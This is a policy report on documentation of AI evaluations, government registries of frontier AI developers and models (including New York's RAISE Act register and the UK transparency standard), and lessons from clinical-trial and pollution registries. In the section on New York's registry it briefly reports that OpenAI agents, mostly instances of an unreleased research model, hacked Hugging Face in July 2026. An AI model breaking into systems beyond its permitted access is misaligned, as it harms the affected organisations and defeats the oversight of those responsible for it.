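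The reader now knows that the 99.4% is GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, in a collection by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If another developer claimed a score "on MATH" after using an easier part of the test, that score would belong in a different place in the hierarchy.

Sorting results this way takes judgement. The *Evaluation Cards* paper lists MMLU-Pro as a single benchmark, while the website's guide uses it as an example of a composite. Software does most of the sorting. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, it correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. Misidentifying benchmarks can make two different tests look like one test with conflicting scores, or hide a real conflict by splitting one test into two.

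### What the June 2026 audit found

The website's designers used it to audit 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric. Of the 50,461 groups, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

Only two settings count as basic for ordinary tests: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Both take a few words to report, so the effort of reporting them can't explain why they are missing. Tests of agents also require a plan and limits, and no group of agent results included either. A result reported with all these settings may still be hard to repeat, since the audit didn't cover hardware or the starting point for random choices.

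For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and independent testers had reported, the independent testers' results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' results included 0.0%. The comparison is useful because it covers the same models and tests, but a figure of exactly zero calls for caution. Developers do sometimes describe settings in their system cards, as Anthropic did when it corrected one in June 2026. Some of the gap may come from sources that copied a developer's score without the details around it.

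Benchmark documentation looks even thinner. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 expected fields, or 10.7%. However, this figure depends heavily on another piece of software, which writes descriptions of benchmarks from papers and other public sources and had covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description were 93% complete on average, compared with 11% for the others. If that pattern holds generally, the median benchmark is one the software had not yet described, and describing another 107 would raise the median sharply even if no benchmark's creator published anything new.

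The audit also found that 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so readers usually can't compare a score with a second measurement. Among 181 groups with scores from several organisations, 94 had scores that differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, one organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%.

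The 98.2% figure is probably too high for the whole field, because the repository doesn't contain every published result. The single party is also often an independent tester. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of combinations involving agent benchmarks and 0.8% of those involving safety benchmarks. The safety figure may be too low, because many of the safety tests in system cards are the developer's own and may never reach the repository.

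### What readers wanted

Between February and April 2026 the designers interviewed 12 people who run or use AI tests, including staff of government agencies, evaluators at start-ups and an assistant to a European politician. They asked what decisions the interviewees made with test results and what information was usually missing, then watched them try the website.

Nearly all the technical evaluators were concerned about whether they could repeat a test. The policy specialists all wanted to know who had reported a score, and they wanted plain conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. The website therefore shows each record in both a summary view and a research view. Where the research view lists a missing temperature setting, readers of the summary see that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

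One interviewee called the time saved "huge". But the designers recruited people through their own networks, mostly in North America, and acknowledge they may have missed critics. The interviews were also about what readers need, so they can't show whether developers would report more as a result. The interviews do partly address a complaint from people who fill in documentation, who say they can't picture their readers.

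### Could these registries change what developers publish?

| Registry | Who writes the entries | How it could encourage disclosure | How it could discourage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reports | The organisation itself | Companies learn what their peers say they do | Ticking a box can replace describing a practice |
| Transparency index reports | The company, or researchers if it declines | Declining can still lead to a public entry | Companies can lose interest between editions |
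| Hugging Face scores | The developer or any user | The form is short and users already visit the page | A score without settings counts as complete |
| Every Eval Ever | Anyone | Software copies settings from test logs | A partial record is acceptable |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Software, from other sources | Missing settings appear beside the score | Readers learn that nearly everyone omits them |

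The last entry in the table could be a serious problem, because a developer that reads the audit will learn that leaving out the temperature is normal. A registry that named the few developers that report it might have a better effect than one that gave only an overall percentage.

None of these registries has before-and-after data that could show whether it changed reporting practices. The transparency index has scored some companies three times, but its questions changed. The OECD's two rounds differ in both questions and participants. Every Eval Ever has grown to about 229,000 results, according to the EvalEval Coalition, but many of these existed elsewhere before anyone added them. *Evaluation Cards* keeps dated snapshots, but trend tracking is still only planned. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever: "Once the community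 sets a new standard, reporting practices shift." Batzner has a stake in the project, and the article gives no figures to support this prediction.

Better evidence may soon be possible because Hugging Face is adding benchmarks to Community Evals gradually. Researchers could check whether reporting improves faster for the benchmarks it has added than for similar ones it hasn't. More frequent reporting of settings in Every Eval Ever may only mean that more people use the conversion software, so researchers should also check developers' own system cards, where an increase would more likely reflect a norm.

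Critics could object that these registries expose gaps without closing them. *Evaluation Cards* gives no grades or pass mark because its designers want to make omissions visible, not enforce a standard. Its online guide calls a missing detail "a claim deliberately not made", which excuses developers that simply forgot and unfairly blames those whose details the software failed to find.

Defenders can reply that governments and buyers can't act on a gap until someone has measured it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects the OECD's reports to help business customers compare AI products and, eventually, to help policymakers. The *Evaluation Cards* team is in contact with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. In a partial precedent, the EU's AI Office reportedly sent some of its first requests to companies that had not published training-data summaries. But those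 companies were legally required to publish them, and no law named here requires anyone to report a temperature setting.

Buyers and regulators also need to know who reported the results with missing settings. *Evaluation Cards* lists 213 results for GPT-5, and 202 of them lack a basic setting. Independent parties reported 186 of the 213 and OpenAI reported the other 27, so most of the missing settings would still be missing even if OpenAI fully documented its own results. A buyer could ask OpenAI for the settings behind those 27 before signing a contract. Leaderboards and independent testers have no model to sell, so getting their settings would take some other kind of pressure.

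## Government registries of AI models and systems

Governments can make registration compulsory, unlike the researchers, industry groups and OECD that run other registries. China, the EU and New York State require certain companies to register, and the United Kingdom requires its own departments to publish records of the algorithms they use. The best evidence on uptake comes from the British register, which had only a handful of entries until publishing became compulsory and members of parliament began asking about it. The proposed registries of frontier models would share most of their information only with officials, which limits how far they could change what developers expect of each other.

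### The case for registering frontier models

The best-known proposal came four months after GPT-4. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that officials could not say who was training the most powerful models, what safety tests those companies ran or who would get access. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to give the government a confidential description of each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not the model itself.

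*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the first proposal in detail. Hadfield is a co-author, and Hadfield's two co-authors on the first proposal collaborated on the paper, so it isn't independent support for that proposal.

Both proposals treat registration as an ordinary first step in regulation. Stockbrokers register, as do laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and, in the EU, companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical in a year. Registration gives the state somebody to contact and, if necessary, take to court. McKernon and colleagues add that running a registry would teach officials about AI, and that governments could share the information quickly in an international emergency.

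The claim that governments know almost nothing about AI models is weaker than it was in 2023, because the EU, California and New York now require developers to hand over or publish some documents. A registry could duplicate that information. But it could also collect basic facts that are still missing, such as how much computing power many developers use, and make them available at least to officials.

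### Which models would count

Hadfield and colleagues wanted a threshold slightly above GPT-4, defined by both size and capability. McKernon and colleagues suggested figures. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses while running)
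- at least 10²³ operations, if developers trained it mainly on data about a high-risk area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it demonstrably makes harm in that area easier

The thresholds were chosen to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California and New York still use that threshold.

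Thresholds like these go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer resources. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its developer would not have to register it. Adding thresholds for data and parameters doesn't help much, since an efficient model may be small on all three measures. The lower threshold for high-risk areas would cover some of these models, but only if they are specialised or have been shown to be dangerous.

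McKernon and colleagues accept that the numbers would need continual revision. They would prefer to use tests of dangerous capabilities, but thought in 2024 that the tests weren't good enough. A capability threshold can also become outdated, though in the opposite direction. If a government had fixed the threshold just above GPT-4, the registry would now be full of models that nobody considers especially dangerous. Someone has to keep revising either kind of threshold, and developers will lobby over where it is set.

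It is also unclear what counts as a new model. GPT-3 was originally a family of eight models and has since grown to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues borrow a solution from drug regulation, where one entry can cover several strengths of the same medicine. A developer would register a family of models and describe its most capable members in full. A new version would need another full entry only if it exceeded the previous maximum by some margin, such as 20%, in size, computing power, training data or a dangerous capability. For example, if the largest training run in a family used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer would only have to name a new version that used 2.3 × 10²⁶.

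This saves a lot of paperwork, but the rule needs careful wording. If officials compare each version with the previous one rather than with the last full entry, a developer could raise its computing power by 19% four times, doubling it without filing a full description. Developers would have to check their entries twice a year, which would limit the problem.

### Burden, leaks and licensing

Anyone who has to fill in the form will ask how long it takes. McKernon and colleagues say that a registry should be minimal and should mostly collect information that developers already have. Their main list covers:

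- the company's details and whether the model is open
- its size, computing power, architecture and hardware
- the amount, type and source of its training data
- security measures
- the developer's own test results
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release

That list is reasonable, but each item can expand. For test results, they suggest asking for methods, overall and detailed scores, successful attempts to get around safeguards and, where possible, the result on each question. A frontier developer has all of this on file. Assembling it twice a year in a form a regulator could use would still take real work, though little compared with what it takes to train such a model. The burden would be more serious for small companies if the threshold fell far enough to include them.

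Leaks are a bigger concern. A complete registry would hold the training methods and security arrangements of every leading developer in one place, which would make it an attractive target for foreign governments and competitors. Hadfield and colleagues say the registry should be highly secure, and McKernon and colleagues suggest following international security standards. These proposals are less reassuring now than when they were made, because AI agents have become much better at breaking into computer systems. A government could reduce the risk by collecting less. For instance, it could leave out the location of data centres, which would be useful to a saboteur and is not needed to find out who is training a model.

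Another concern is that registration will turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues distinguish the two. A licensing scheme controls who may do something and can take a product off the market, whereas a registry only records what exists. They say their proposed registry isn't a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list licences, compulsory off switches and restricted access among the things a registry could later make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it.

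The proposed penalties bring registration even closer to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to use an unregistered model, and would remove a model from the register if its developer lied about it. Together, these rules would let officials take a model off the market. Unlike a licence, though, registration would be open to any developer who filled in the form honestly, however dangerous the model. I think the critics are right that a registry would make licensing easier to introduce, but that is an objection only if licensing would be a mistake.

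Both proposals would also use the ban on using unregistered models to make developers comply. Phone makers and software companies would refuse to buy a model without proof of registration, so the government would need fewer inspectors. McKernon and colleagues would add fines based on annual turnover. The ban would be less effective for models that anyone can download, because removing a model from the register doesn't remove copies already in circulation, and few governments would prosecute ordinary users.

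### New York's register of developers

New York has created a state registry that resembles a national one, though it registers companies rather than models. It applies to frontier developers above the RAISE Act's thresholds for computing power and revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November 2026 and that companies have until 1 January 2027 to complete it. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the registry. The office was still very small that autumn, and Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee only in late September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

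The law on the disclosure statement, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), asks for four things:

- the company's name and every other name it trades under
- its head office and each office in New York
- its owners
- three people the state can contact

Private companies must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the past five years, while publicly traded companies must name only owners of 50% or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

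Registered companies share the cost of running the system, so a company that stays out leaves the others with a larger bill. This could lead companies to report rivals that haven't registered, which no voluntary registry has given them a financial reason to do.

The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue above which the law applies. A fine of 1% of turnover, of the kind McKernon and colleagues recommend, would be at least $5 million. However, the law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the law as also allowing the attorney general's much larger penalties when a company fails to file. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Because the form is so short, companies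 have little to gain from refusing to file it.

The form is short because it leaves out nearly everything in the earlier proposals. It has no field for a model's name, computing power, training data or test results. Developers send DIGIT their incident reports and internal risk summaries separately, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts these from the state's public records law. From 2028 the office will produce an annual report on incidents that combines the figures and omits the companies' names.

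New York's law is broader in one respect than McKernon and colleagues' proposal, which requires registration only before a model's public release. A large developer in New York needs a current statement even to develop a frontier model. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of an unreleased research model. A registry tied to public release would have had no entry for that model. New York's registry wouldn't have listed it either, but would at least have named the company and a contact person.

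The public will see a list of the companies that have filed. The law excludes only contact details from the list, so DIGIT could apparently publish the ownership information too, but it doesn't have to. If a company is missing, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is breaking the law or trained its models with less than 10²⁶ operations. For them to tell, the office would need to say which companies it thinks should register.

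The register also may not last, because President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The White House told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

### Who registers elsewhere

Government registries cover either companies that supply AI or public bodies that use it. Both kinds are called AI registers, which makes them easy to confuse. The descriptions of the Chinese, EU and New York City registers in this table come from McKernon and colleagues.

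| Registry | Who registers | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, from 2019 | City agencies | The name, purpose and function of each algorithmic tool, and later details of its training data |
| China, announced in 2021 | Companies whose algorithms generate content or could influence public opinion | The provider's name, the area of use and a self-assessment |
| United Kingdom, from 2021 | Public bodies | How and why they use each algorithmic tool |
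| EU high-risk database, under the 2024 AI Act | Suppliers of systems for uses such as education and law enforcement | Mainly contact details |
| New York State, from November 2026 | Large frontier developers | Identity, offices, owners and contacts |

China's register is the closest of these to a general register of AI companies. The government announced it for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, and extended it in 2022 and 2023 to cover generative AI. A company must file within ten days of launch if its system has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people, regardless of the model's size. McKernon and colleagues conclude that the register exists mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent disruption. It shows that a government can get AI companies to file, but filings made to satisfy a censor are little evidence of whether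 those companies feel obliged to tell the public about their safety tests.

The EU's draft AI Act of 2023 would have required developers of foundation models to enter details about them in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues offered their confidential registry as an alternative. Under the final law, the database covers high-risk systems, which the law defines by use, so an AI system that marks exams can need an entry even when the general-purpose model it is built on doesn't. McKernon and colleagues describe the high-risk database as mostly a contact directory, with the real safety duties elsewhere in the Act.

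Several cities, including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, keep registers of the algorithms their own governments use. These registers matter more to residents than to competing developers. Someone refused a benefit, for example, may want to know whether software played a part in the decision, but has little use for a frontier developer's system card.

### What made British public bodies publish

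The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in November 2021, gives public bodies a common template and a public website for their records. In 2020, an algorithm that estimated grades for pupils who could not sit exams during the pandemic had favoured private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that openness beforehand could have reduced the harm from failures like this.

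A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts directly with the public. The records cover a wide range of tools, including one that selects garages for inspection because their vehicle safety tests look suspicious and one that Camden Council in London uses to find tenants who are falling behind on rent.

Publishing algorithmic transparency records was voluntary for more than two years. In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to publish them, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The requirement took effect in phases from March 2024. The rest of the public sector is encouraged, but not required, to publish records.

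| Date | Records published | Who reported the count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| March 2025 | 33 | A parliamentary committee |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service, which runs the standard |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

While publication was voluntary, public bodies published about one record every four months. Between May 2025 and April 2026, they published six a month. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. The department responsible for the standard is one of the two with the most records.

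The first two years were a test of what a registry can do by itself. Public bodies had a template and a public place to put their records, but most published nothing. Computer Weekly reports that in a survey by the National Audit Office, the government's independent spending watchdog, eight of the 32 organisations that answered said they were always or usually compliant with the standard. The whole register then had seven records. Some of the eight may have had no tools that needed one, but others were probably claiming to follow a practice they didn't follow. Their claims were hard to check because the register didn't show which records were missing.

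The cause of the later growth is harder to identify. The duty is an obvious candidate, but a year after it began there were still only 33 records. Parliament was also paying attention by then. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, questioned senior officials on 30 January 2025, according to the notice for its *Use of AI in Government* (2025). PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reports that the government had published ten new records two days earlier. Officials must have started writing them well before that week, but the hearing may have determined when they were published.

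In its March report, the Public Accounts Committee (2025) said that progress was slow and too few departments were reporting. The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* adds that the MPs had counted 33 records and asked for an update within six months on departments' compliance. By early May there were 59 records. Political pressure may explain the increase, but so may the phased extension of the duty to more departments, and there is no comparison group to separate the two effects.

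The government also made publishing records easier. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes how the team rewrote the template's prompts after the first 50 or so records so that staff would need fewer drafts. In July 2025, the team began offering public bodies help finding their tools and writing the records.

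Publishing seems to have spread slightly beyond the bodies required to do it. Of 36 records that the team described as recent in May 2025, ten came from local councils and the devolved governments, which didn't have to publish. They may have seen other bodies publishing and followed them, as a threshold model would predict, or just responded to a request from the team. Ten records are also very few for a country with hundreds of councils.

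By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by that March, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. This is an achievement, but the departments drew up the list themselves, so a tool they overlooked or decided was exempt wouldn't count as missing. The target also left out tools identified after March and those of the many public agencies attached to departments. When asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, a minister pointed to the standard these records follow (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). But the standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public, so it doesn't provide a full list of the AI the government uses.

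The number of records doesn't show whether anyone benefits from them. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it evaluated their effect on public trust, but its announcement gives no results. The announcement describes the method as an analysis of published records, which could show whether the records are clear but not whether they affected trust. An AI research centre in Montreal has carried out an outside review, and the government is considering its recommendations.

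Government departments have less reason for secrecy than AI developers, because they don't compete for customers and have no rivals who might copy a tool like the one for garage inspections. Ministers can also order them to publish. If departments still mostly ignored a voluntary register, frontier developers could well do the same. But developers release their products publicly, so a registry of frontier models could list each release without waiting for a submission and show which documents were missing. The British register can't do this for tools that nobody outside the department has heard of.

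### Who gets to see the entries

Both proposals for a national registry would keep nearly everything confidential. In McKernon and colleagues' version, the public could look up a model and learn whether its developer had registered it, but nothing else. They argue that details of architecture and training could help competitors and speed up a race between companies, and that test results could show criminals how to misuse a model. They also admit that confidentiality has a political advantage, because developers would resist the registry less and governments could set it up faster.

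Confidential filings can help officials find out who is approaching a dangerous capability, see trends across companies and reach the right person in an emergency. Officials can also compare what a company tells them in private with what it tells the public. New York's law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a regulator who has the company's own risk summaries can spot one much more easily. So a confidential registry could make companies more honest in their public documents, if officials have the time and skill to check them.

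A registry that keeps filings secret does much less for a norm among developers, because a norm depends on what developers believe about each other. A company can't see whether its rivals gave full answers or one-line ones. Customers can't choose a company because it answered properly, and critics can't cite a bad answer. Developers may assume that their rivals obey the law, but that assumption depends on the law and would probably disappear if a court struck the law down.

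Granovetter's model shows why it matters whether filings are public. In the earlier example, a law that made one reluctant developer publish led all the others to publish too, starting with two that had been waiting to see two companies do so. If the law had instead required a confidential filing, which only the government could read, those two would still have seen only one company publish, and no other developer would have joined.

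Confidential filing could weaken the pressure to publish. A company accused of hiding its test results can reply that the regulator has them. Google gave a similar answer in 2025 when it told reporters that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. An outside test is better than none, but critics must trust an assessment they can't read.

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This seems worthwhile because more officials would know about the risks, but developers wouldn't learn anything more about each other.

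A registry could keep companies' answers secret and still publish which fields each company had completed. Anyone, including rivals and critics, could then see that a developer had filed results from outside testers but left its security measures blank. They could not see whether the answers were any good, so a company could fill every field with vague sentences. Officials could reduce that problem by marking answers as inadequate.

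New York may be able to try something like this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements, including having developers send it their safety frameworks. If the office linked to each company's framework and latest system card beside its name, and left a blank where a document didn't exist, its list would show what large developers publish as well as which of them have registered.

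## Registries in medicine and other fields

Medicine has had shared registries much longer than AI has, and researchers have measured their effects far better. Scientists registered relatively few clinical trials until leading journals refused to publish unregistered ones, then registered thousands within a few months. They have been slower to post their results, even though a US law requires it. AI developers don't depend on anyone quite the way scientists depend on journals, so a registry would probably affect them less.

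### The journals' deadline

If a company runs ten clinical trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think too highly of the drug. A registry that lists all ten from the start lets outsiders see that the company never published the other eight.

A 1997 US law required sponsors, the companies and other organisations responsible for trials, to register certain trials of treatments for serious conditions. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 to hold these entries, and it accepted any other trial too. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005), Zarin, Tse and Ide, who all worked at the government library that runs the registry, counted the entries before and after the journals' rule took effect. By May 2005 the registry held 11,025 trials of treatments, but only 273 came from universities, foundations and other groups outside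 government and industry.

The *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* explains that, from 1 July 2005, the journals' rule required researchers to register new trials before enrolling patients, and gave them until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

| Who registered the trials | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | +13% |
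| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | +129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | Almost 18 times as many |

Registrations grew fastest among trials the 1997 law didn't cover, and growth peaked around the journals' deadline. Company trials of the type the law covered rose from 2,010 to 3,516, while those outside it rose from 77 to 1,348. The law therefore can't explain the jump by itself. Neither can access to the registry, which was open to everyone in both May and October.

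Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after linking it to heart problems, and members of Congress introduced bills with penalties of up to $10,000 a day, according to MDedge. These events may also have made companies more willing to register, but they don't explain why universities around the world did so in September 2005. The journals' rule best explains the timing, but the journals could not have required registration without a registry.

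The increase came partly from a backlog of unregistered trials. Registrations in the Japanese registry UMIN-CTR also peaked around September 2005, but then stayed below 40 a month until May 2008. Japan made registration a condition for certain government research grants in April 2007, and monthly numbers stayed low for another year. A gatekeeper's requirement can therefore cause a surge in registrations without making registration routine.

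Over time, though, registration became normal. Companies and researchers at first resisted it as burdensome and bad for competition, according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008). Both objections are also common against AI disclosure. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the registry listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of which US law did not require anyone to register. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, now calls registration a minimum best practice. The journals have never dropped their registration requirement, so we can't tell how many researchers would continue to register trials without it.

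### Registered, but with what information?

Some companies registered their trials without revealing much. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials listed a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. The registry's staff could reject an empty field but could not require a useful answer. By October, only one of Merck's 184 trials had such an entry, so companies can improve their entries quickly when they want them to count.

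Companies were less consistent about naming the main outcome, the result by which a trial will be judged. A company that doesn't name it in advance can choose the most flattering result afterwards. Zarin and colleagues found the main outcome field blank in 24% of the company trials registered between May and October. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, and Novartis for 8 of 239.

Many of the completed fields were also vague. Among 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies, only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, such as "Mortality from any cause at 30 days". Another 17% were no more precise than "Clinical response". The audits of Hugging Face found the same problem in model cards.

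### The duty to post results

A second US law, passed in 2007, required sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the data for a trial's main outcome. Which trials the law covered remained unclear until 2017, when a clearer rule took effect.

| Count | Trials | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study published in 2015 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
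| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| October 2023 | 19,429 | – | 77.7% |
| FDA analysis, 2026 | – | – | 70.4% |

The first row comes from a study described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines*. That study included some trials that the law did not cover. The second row is from DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. The 2023 figure is from Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* and apparently includes late reports. The last row is from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. Each row covers different trials, so the table shows only roughly how compliance changed.

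Without a legal duty, sponsors rarely post results on the registry. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov without results, about 90% of those that should have had them under the World Health Organization's guidance. Only four of the 1,468 seemed to fall under the US law, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, though a court ruling that year means the number was probably higher. The results were missing even though the universities had registered the trials on the same website as American sponsors and had clear international guidance.

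Companies applying to sell a new drug behaved very differently. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, studied the trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the 2007 law's requirements and all 41 later ones. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* found that registration of trials behind new heart and diabetes drugs rose from 70% to 100%.

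A company that needs the FDA's approval has a reason to keep its records in order, which may explain why these trials did so much better than the rest. But companies that win approval may also be better organised, and neither study had a comparison group that the law didn't cover.

### Fines that nobody paid

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for not reporting trial results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any enforcement under the 2017 rule.

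The agency usually sends a preliminary warning first. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the agency can send a formal notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply before a possible fine. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that researchers obtained 58 preliminary warnings from 2013 to April 2021, when the agency sent its first formal notice. By April 2026 it had sent 232 warnings and eight notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no fine for any of the eight. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October 2026.

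A notice may work even without a fine. Public Citizen says that four of the first five sponsors to receive a notice had dealt with the problem by July 2023. Campaigners petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines, but the agency refused and agreed only to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Europe has a similar rule, and a 2018 study found 49.5% compliance. The European Medicines Agency has launched enforcement measures, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

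### Reminders and public lists

The FDA's commissioner accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Two lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) say instead that sponsors often don't know about the duty to report results, or forget it while they concentrate on publishing in a journal.

In a 2014 experiment summarised in Applied Clinical Trials, Maruani and colleagues tested whether email reminders get people to post trial results. They took 379 trials of drugs already on sale that had finished recruiting, had at least one US site and had posted no results. They chose 190 at random and emailed the people responsible. The emails looked like a survey but mentioned the legal duty to post results.

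After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had results online, compared with 13% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After six months the figures were 24% and 14%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For 48 of the trials, sponsors had submitted results before the first email but the registry had not yet posted them. Excluding those trials, the six-month figures were 12% and 3%.

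Forgetfulness therefore explains some of the missing results, and a registry could reduce it cheaply by sending automatic reminders. But about three quarters of the trials in the email group still had no results after six months. The experiment also provides little evidence about norms, because the emails were private and didn't include information about what other sponsors were doing.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It sent them all at once, which makes their effect hard to measure. If it had delayed a random half by six months, it could have repeated Maruani and colleagues' experiment with far more trials.

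Public criticism is another way to pressure sponsors. DeVito and colleagues built a website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that names every overdue trial, ranks sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. It was still being updated in November 2026. The share of trials reported on time stopped rising in July 2018, a few months after the team began tracking it. The share reported at all was higher by 2023, but that can happen simply because late sponsors eventually report. Naming late reporters may well help, but nobody has shown by how much, and the site names every sponsor the law covers, which leaves no unnamed group for comparison.

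### Pollution figures and radiology software

Since 1987, the US Toxics Release Inventory has required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Reported releases of the original chemicals later fell by 42% from their 1988 level, according to the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. Supporters of disclosure often credit the inventory with declines like this.

Critics have questioned whether the reported reductions are real. Companies estimate their own releases, and *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, warns that some estimates are far too low. Reported releases can also fall because production or the estimation method changed. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) describes a telephone survey of factories about the causes of their reductions.

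Even a real fall in toxic releases may have a cause other than disclosure. The economist Bui studied oil refineries by comparing states with different rules on toxic chemicals. She concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the decline but did not cause it alone. Rules on other pollutants can also reduce toxic releases as a side effect. Total releases fell by 21% from 2013 to 2022, which the EPA, the environmental agency that runs the inventory, attributes mainly to metal mines disposing of less on land. A registry of AI developers' own figures, such as energy use or the share of code that humans review, would need outside checks for the same reasons.

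The closest existing parallel to an AI registry may be a public register of AI products for radiology. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 products certified for sale in Europe. They found most of the products through trade exhibitions, online marketplaces and news, so they did not have to wait for companies to register. Some companies refused to appear on the register's website. For 64 of the products, van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence that the product worked.

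*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of 173 products had evidence by 2023, up from 36% in the first count. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share rose from 39% to 81%. Some of that increase reflects the products' age, since studies take time to publish. But about half of the 88 newly listed products also had evidence, a higher share than for the whole market in the first count.

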